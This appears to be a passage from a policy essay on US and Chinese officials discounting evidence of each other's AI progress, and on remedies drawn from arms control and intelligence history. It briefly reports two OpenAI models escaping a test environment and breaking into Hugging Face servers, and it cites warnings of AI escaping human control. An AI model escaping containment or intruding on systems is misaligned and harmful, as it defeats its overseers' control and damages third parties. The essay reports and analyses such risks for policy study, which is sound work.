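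The chip shortage makes these doubts convenient but cannot explain all of them. Michael Mazarr of RAND works in the United States, which has plenty of chips, and he also thinks that superintelligence will probably require new kinds of models. The merit of Zhu and Yao's argument about the physical world does not depend on how many chips China has.

Other Chinese skeptics question the economic value of AI. Jiang Yuhao, a scholar whose essay ChinaTechNews summarizes, argued in the autumn of 2026 that heavy American investment had raised productivity in software and data centers but hardly anywhere else. Jiang also thought current models could handle only tasks that people can spell out. Even if Jiang is right, slow economic gains would not rule out a dangerous military or hacking capability.

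### What Chinese officials and Party journals said in 2026

Chinese readers had information about American progress and the fears it caused. In January, the People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, described how two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. One of the two was a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released.

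Zhong's article cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI completely, and Yann LeCun's view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behavior onto machines. Zhong concludes that loss of control is a real risk and blames the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety.

A week earlier, Xi had told a conference in Shanghai that AI should run "both fast and steady", like a good horse. Qiushi's commentary on the speech, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), said speed comes from independent innovation, strong industries and practical uses. The government has consistently presented safety as a condition of development, not a reason to stop.

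In September, American warnings of human extinction reached a wide audience. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, translated a Global Times article on the fears of three Anthropic researchers. *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry saw no reason for a pause and promised to continue developing AI openly "for the benefit of all". The same week, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay about the risks of AI. Chen put deepfakes, foreign influence and social instability first and did not mention extinction, according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026) reports that he saw an immediate danger to the Party's hold on power.

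Like Trump's remarks, Chen's essay describes what AI might do to the speaker's own country and gives no estimate of the rival's program. A security minister who worries most about propaganda would watch American AI companies for different things than one who expects them to build a decisive weapon.

Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April because of its hacking ability. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a September essay on AI and the world order, treats the later Mythos 5 mainly as a competitor that China had overtaken. Zhou reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored higher on one test of reasoning about software flaws, and concludes that the gap with the United States is narrowing. Zhou's examples all favor Chinese models. A high score for analyzing flaws also does not establish that a model can exploit them, and the British and American testers had found Kimi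 K3 weak at exploitation.

In the essay, Zhou writes that the United States treats AI as an important instrument of national security and is trying to secure its lead with $500 billion of computing infrastructure. Zhou also sees a deep contradiction in the American military using AI against Iran while the Pentagon labels leading AI companies a supply-chain risk.

The strongest official language came in November, after a series of striking AI results in the United States. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, a Qiushi article on AI governance, Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control, and warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The passage names no American company or result. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by jacquesthibs, called it the strongest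 language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

Qing did not ask anyone to slow down. The article accuses certain countries, without naming them, of repeatedly imposing export controls and excluding developing countries from rule-making, and says the resulting mistrust blocks cooperation on military AI. The warning is useful to Beijing because a shared danger strengthens its case for shared technology. The argument is self-interested, as an American company's warning about China is, but it could also be sincere.

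### Doubting a decisive breakthrough on the merits

Some of the best-informed skeptics have no obvious wish to protect chip sales or a summit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a world-changing technology like electricity or the internet, not a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position for a period of much faster progress in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will determine how fast society changes. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it.

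They also doubt that AI will soon automate AI research, which most forecasts of a sudden leap rely on. AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they see a widening gap between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. The mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026 do not refute this, because proofs are among the easiest work to check. But if most of AI research turns out to be checkable too, their argument is much weaker.

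Mazarr similarly expects no single moment to give one country control over the other. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. He thinks leaders on both sides will be able to see this, and that Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise describes the contest as a marathon of adoption, not a sprint to AGI.

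Hacking is the hardest case for this view because a tool that breaks into computers can work on the day it is finished, without clinical trials or new factories. The skeptics can answer that even severe attacks need not give one state lasting dominance. They doubt that AI will bring a decisive victory, but they do not say that rival programs are harmless, and Mazarr himself expects a series of serious AI dangers to begin soon.

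Honest doubters should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. Lord Cherwell, for example, could have named evidence about the German rocket's weight that would have changed his. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with better models because they want early warning if they are wrong. Mazarr says that a single, profound threshold would change his analysis, and he thinks intelligence on AI will become more important than reporting on rival armies. Both are doing the opposite of willful ignorance by asking for more investigation of the subject they doubt.

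### Applying the three-part test

| Statement or reaction | Was credible evidence available? | Was there a stake in disbelief? | Did they treat the evidence unequally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials' surprise at R1 | Yes, for a few weeks | Yes, for those who relied on chip controls | Unknown |
| Lutnick's "trailing far behind" | Yes, from his own department | Yes, it credited his government's policy | In what he chose to publicize |
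| Krishnan on imminent AGI | Yes, but experts disagreed | Yes, it supported chip sales | Unknown |
| Trump's "hoax" | Yes, including the Five Eyes warning | Yes, he opposed strict regulation | Unknown |
| Beijing's refusal to pause | Yes, state media carried it | Yes, a pause could leave China behind | Unknown |
| Chinese doubts about scaling | Yes, but experts disagreed | Yes, China lacked chips | Not by Zhu or Yao, as far as their arguments show |

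Lutnick's boast is the easiest statement to classify. His department published the facts that qualified it and kept testing, so he was advertising rather than avoiding information. The statements marked "unknown" could still be cases of willful ignorance, but the test cannot classify them without internal documents, which are not available.

The most useful evidence about Krishnan would be what he thought before he joined the government and whether he asked to see the best case for imminent AGI. His word "proven" was too strong, since a few disappointing months could not prove anything about the next few years, but honest people are often overconfident. Trump changed his tone within weeks of the "hoax" remark. He may have learned something or wanted an agreement with Xi, and his public statements fit either explanation.

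Beijing's statements are also hard to interpret because officials and scholars in China write with the Party's line in mind. Qing's warning could reflect a private estimate that American AI is becoming dangerous, or a search for better arguments against export controls. The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI, which could mean that China's leaders are uninterested, skeptical, or keeping their plans secret.

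## Remedies: what makes evidence harder to ignore

Governments have tried several ways to make inconvenient evidence harder to dismiss, usually after a serious failure. Most of the results come from arms control and military intelligence, because governments have only begun to try them on AI.

### Responses agreed in advance

Fred Iklé wanted governments to decide on their political, economic and military responses before anyone cheated. He called this "a program to deter evasion", according to Roberts, who notes that Iklé was pessimistic about its chances.

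Washington soon had reason to take the advice. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961. The United States held an underground test within two weeks but took until April 1962 to begin a full series in the atmosphere. When the Senate considered a treaty banning atmospheric tests in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support depend on several safeguards, including staying ready to resume such tests promptly. The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric testing. It may not have wanted to, so its restraint can't be attributed entirely to the safeguard. But the safeguard meant that an official who reported a violation would not also have had to ask for a new test program.

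Announcing a response works less well when nobody has prepared it or wants to carry it out. In August 2012 President Obama warned Syria that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. The following April, the White House told senators that its intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used them on a small scale, and said it needed more proof. Asking for more proof was sensible after the mistaken intelligence on Iraq, but it also postponed a decision that few people in Washington wanted to make. A much larger attack in August 2013 ended the argument over evidence. Obama then asked Congress to approve a strike, but before it voted, Russia arranged a deal under which Syria gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. The threat helped produce that deal only once the evidence was overwhelming, and Syria used sarin again in 2017.

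Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has applied Iklé's idea to AI. His CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), recommends that the government track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that matter most. It also recommends that officials rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington might act to keep China from reaching AGI. At an online event a week later, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures, which in his report range from espionage to strikes on data centers.

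Writing the standard down early would help with the hardest part of the three-part test. If officials record in advance what evidence would convince them, they can't quietly demand more later. They may still argue that the evidence falls short, but others can compare their argument with the written standard.

The press treated the proposal as more belligerent than it was. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summed it up as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens" and wrote that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable. The report only supposes that AGI is near, to think through the consequences, and makes no prediction about it. The Chinese news site Guancha condemned the proposal for turning a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. A government that publishes its criteria must expect them to alarm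 its rival, which may perhaps keep its program just short of meeting them. Secret criteria avoid both problems but are easier for leaders to abandon.

### Triggers and false alarms

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how China might use them in the future. Some arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is running a dangerous secret program. A warning system detects such a program 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

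0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32 percent

A government that attacked at every alarm would hit a harmless program about two times in three. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the chance that the program was dangerous would rise from about one in three to 81 percent. Independence is hard to achieve, though. British experts in 1943 had many reports about the German rocket, but they interpreted them all using the same wrong assumption about its fuel.

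Cold War planners faced this problem with nuclear forces that had to react within minutes. According to a passage on missile warning reproduced by the blog Isegoria, such a force "poses an awful choice whenever we think we have warning" but are not sure. Albert Wohlstetter, whose RAND essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* discussed the risk of accidental war, had helped devise a partial answer called the "fail-safe" procedure. Bombers could take off on an uncertain warning but had to turn back unless they received a further order to attack.

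In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show an incoming Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews quickly started their engines, a step that was easy to undo, and officers stood them down after checking other sensors.

Stokes's idea would be safer for AI if it also separated the decision to investigate from the decision to attack. The first alarm would require agencies to collect more intelligence, ask outside specialists to look for innocent explanations and brief a few legislators by a fixed date. Sabotage or a strike would need a separate decision based on new evidence. The trigger for an investigation can be sensitive because a false alarm would waste only time and money. A trigger for an attack would have to be so strict that it might not fire in time. CNAS acknowledges that AGI's arrival may be neither a distinct event nor visible to outsiders, which is another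 reason not to make an attack automatic.

### Duties to report and duties to certify

Since the 1980s, American law has required annual reports to Congress on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. This requires officials to put something in writing even when the timing is awkward, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do so promptly. The State Department published no such report between 2005 and 2010. In 2013 American officials privately confronted Russia about a cruise missile that they believed broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but they didn't accuse Russia publicly until the July 2014 report. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

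Similar duties are beginning to cover foreign AI. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee's tasks include analyzing what rivals are doing, and it must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The government also publishes tests of Chinese models, but these come from the administration's AI Action Plan, so a president could end them without asking Congress.

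By June 2026, the Commerce Department had published only three of these assessments. *Red Lines*, another CNAS report (Remler, 2026), found that all three appeared weeks or months after the models came out and the technical analysis was complete. Remler wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release and a public report on Chinese AI every six months. The July assessment of Kimi K3 took a week, so a much faster schedule is possible. But three days is only enough to run prepared tests on a model that anyone can download. Such an assessment would not reveal whether a Chinese lab had handed its research over to AI.

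Deadlines can also produce bad estimates. American agencies wrote the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks because senators wanted it before a vote on the war.

A duty to certify is riskier than a duty to report because the law attaches a penalty to one of the possible answers. Let A be what the official loses by honestly refusing to certify, perhaps a canceled summit or a break with a partner. Let q be the chance that a false certificate comes to light and F the official's loss if it does. An official who cares only about these outcomes will sign falsely whenever

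A > q × F

If A is 20, q is one in five and F is 50, the right side is 10, so the official signs. If legislators respond by making the automatic sanctions harsher, they may raise A and make lying more attractive. Officials may not need to lie if the wording is loose, as was the case for the presidents who certified that Pakistan did not "possess" a bomb.

Suppose a law halted all chip sales to China unless the president certified each year that China was not close to AGI. Honestly refusing to certify would cause a very large loss, and nobody agrees on what "close to AGI" means. Congress would probably learn more by asking the agencies for a probability, their reasons and any dissents, then voting separately on what to do, though legislators can also avoid a painful vote.

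### Organized dissent

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, although Israeli intelligence officers had watched both armies mass. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight alone. Good Egyptian sources had supported this belief, but President Anwar Sadat changed his plans in late 1972. Israeli military intelligence also kept this belief after a scare in spring 1973, when Israel raised its alert and no war came.

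In the first days of October 1973, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Israeli military intelligence, wrote two papers arguing that Egypt's military exercise was a cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, kept special listening devices in Egypt switched off while his superiors believed they were working. If so, Zeira clearly chose not to look, although switching the devices on also risked exposing them. The failure was therefore mostly an honest error that had become entrenched, but at least one choice looks worse than that.

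A commission of inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's supreme court, recommended that other agencies produce their own estimates. Military intelligence also created a small unit, known as *Ipcha Mistabra* (Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary"), to argue against its prevailing view. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, has written that the unit employs experienced officers and sends its memos directly to the director and the main decision-makers. In 1973, such a channel would have allowed Siman-Tov's argument to bypass his superior.

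The unit existed on October 7, 2023, when Israel was surprised again, this time by Hamas. The New York Times later reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier and judged it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. In July 2023, an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the warning. The attack shows that a permanent devil's advocate doesn't guarantee that a country will avoid surprise. It doesn't show how useful the unit was in the fifty years between the two disasters, because a memo that leads to a timely alert may prevent the war that would have proved the memo right.

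Experiments suggest that real dissent works better than assigned dissent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people thought more widely about a problem when they faced a real dissenter than when they faced someone assigned to dissent. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in a study of employees and managers, found that groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way, and that a devil's advocate helped less. Everyone knows the advocate is playing a part, so they can discount the argument. A leader can even cite the exercise as proof of having considered the alternative.

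It should be easy to find people who sincerely disagree about AI. An agency could ask a specialist who expects AGI soon and one who doubts it to assess the same intelligence, and have each name an observation that would count against their view. Appointing only one of them would repeat the mistake of Team B, which looked for errors in only one direction.

### Inspectors and shared measurements

Governments that distrust one another's spies may still accept what a neutral inspector finds. In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency in North Korea contradicted the country's account of how it had produced its plutonium. That made it hard for any government to dismiss the accusation as an American invention. The discovery led to a diplomatic crisis and an agreement in 1994, but North Korea eventually built nuclear weapons anyway. Reassuring findings can have even less effect.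 In March 2003 the same agency reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear program in Iraq, and the United States and Britain invaded later that month.

Some critics think AI verification is hopeless. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants an agreement so that it can cheat while American courts hold American companies to the terms. They compare this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. They also say that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, because the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign without any visible change. They think the United States should deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise, and move as fast as it can.

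The objection about uses is sound, because no inspector could watch everything a general-purpose model does, and an agreement that depended on this would fail. But the comparison with Versailles supports a different conclusion from the one Dodge and Hochberg draw. Allied inspectors in the 1920s found a great deal despite German obstruction, and the British and French governments then ignored or suppressed their report. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the violations were known and that political will was missing. Better inspection would not have solved the governments' failure to respond.

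The paper's alternative also depends on finding out what China is doing. It reports that Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly disguised the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese entities sought such chips through cloud services. If officials can't trace the chips, export controls will be as easy to evade as a treaty would be. The paper discloses that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing most of this argument, and that the section's ideas came from one author's conversation with the model. The ideas may still be right, but the section is not an account of the authors' experience with inspections.

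Barnett and Scher (2025) make the opposite case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if built soon. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and halt it if they decide to. Training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes the largest projects fairly visible. Inspectors could therefore count chips and check large computing sites without reading what each model writes.

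Barnett and Scher concede that this visibility could disappear if training methods change. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, including how governments could monitor the chips they already know about, so much of the system remains to be designed. There is a stronger case for starting to build the system than for trusting it, because even a partial count of chips would make it harder to deny that a large project exists, though it would reveal little about whether the project matters.

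A government may also doubt verification because it doesn't want an agreement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute observed in 1985 that it had never been clear how far the superpowers' worries about verification were sincere and how far "a convenient device" for avoiding agreement. One way to test a government's doubts is to ask what inspections would satisfy it, then see whether it changes its demands once they are met.

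Beijing has not made that easy to test. A paper from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI safety should be on the agenda of high-level meetings with the United States and says China is open to dialogue. Dialogue is a much smaller commitment than letting foreigners into a data center.

Outsiders can test released models without a treaty. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American and British evaluators can test them without permission. The evaluators' results are harder to dismiss than a company's own. But a lab can keep its most dangerous system private, where outsiders can't test it.

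Remler adds that comparisons with American models are the wrong measure, because they encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. A model that can run a cyberattack without help is dangerous whether or not an American model does it better. Judging models by absolute thresholds like this one would make it harder to deny the importance of the evidence, provided officials choose the tests before they see the scores, as the American government's evaluators did for DeepSeek V4.

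### Preparing without a verdict

Roberta Wohlstetter ended her book on Pearl Harbor by warning that nothing would provide certainty about an enemy's intentions: "Our plans must work without it." Britain had planned this way in the 1930s. It began building a chain of coastal radar stations while its estimates of German air strength were swinging from too low to too high. They were useful in 1940 whichever estimate was right.

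RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, from April 2026, takes a similar approach to AI. Frelinger and Mueller draw on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry, and propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They want to keep as many options open as possible for leaders who can't know what course AI will take.

Under the strategy Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also keep investing in AI, learn as much as possible about foreign programs and prepare society for serious AI accidents and attacks. Mazarr emphasizes this preparation most, which includes protecting power grids, improving cybersecurity, training the public and planning to operate with damaged systems.

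If a country can absorb an attack, its leaders can wait for better evidence before acting. Mutual assured destruction rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being hit, so neither had to strike on a doubtful warning. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI projects, however, has to act before the rival finishes. Mazarr thinks such a policy would push governments to watch each other with something close to paranoia.

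Resilience also reduces the temptation to stay willfully ignorant, though it won't remove it entirely. A leader with prepared defenses can accept an alarming report without having to choose between a crash program and a war. In the earlier example of a leader who refuses a free report, reading it would become worthwhile if the leader's loss from responding fell from 20 to 8.

These measures are also easier to justify to people who doubt that AGI is near, because hospitals and power companies need protection from ordinary criminals too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum at the US Capitol that looked for "no-regrets" actions, those worth taking however AI develops. In RAND's game about rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place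 before the crisis.

Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), argues that resilience can even win the competition, because small advantages in handling AI accidents add up. As an illustration, suppose AI adds 10 percent a year to the output of two countries that start level, and accidents reduce that by 3 points in one and 2 in the other. After 20 years, the second country's output would be about 20 percent larger. That lead is substantial but hardly decisive, and it depends on the accident rates staying different for two decades.

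Resilience can work against the other remedies. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that no enemy can destroy it, but hidden data centers are harder for inspectors to count, and a rival's analysts may take the concealment as a sign of a secret program. Hardening known sites would avoid some of these problems. Resilience could also become an excuse for not investigating a rival, since a government that feels safe has less reason to look. Mazarr guards against that by making intelligence on foreign AI part of the strategy. Without that intelligence, a government would still be better protected, but it might not learn in time that a rival had built something its defenses could not stop.
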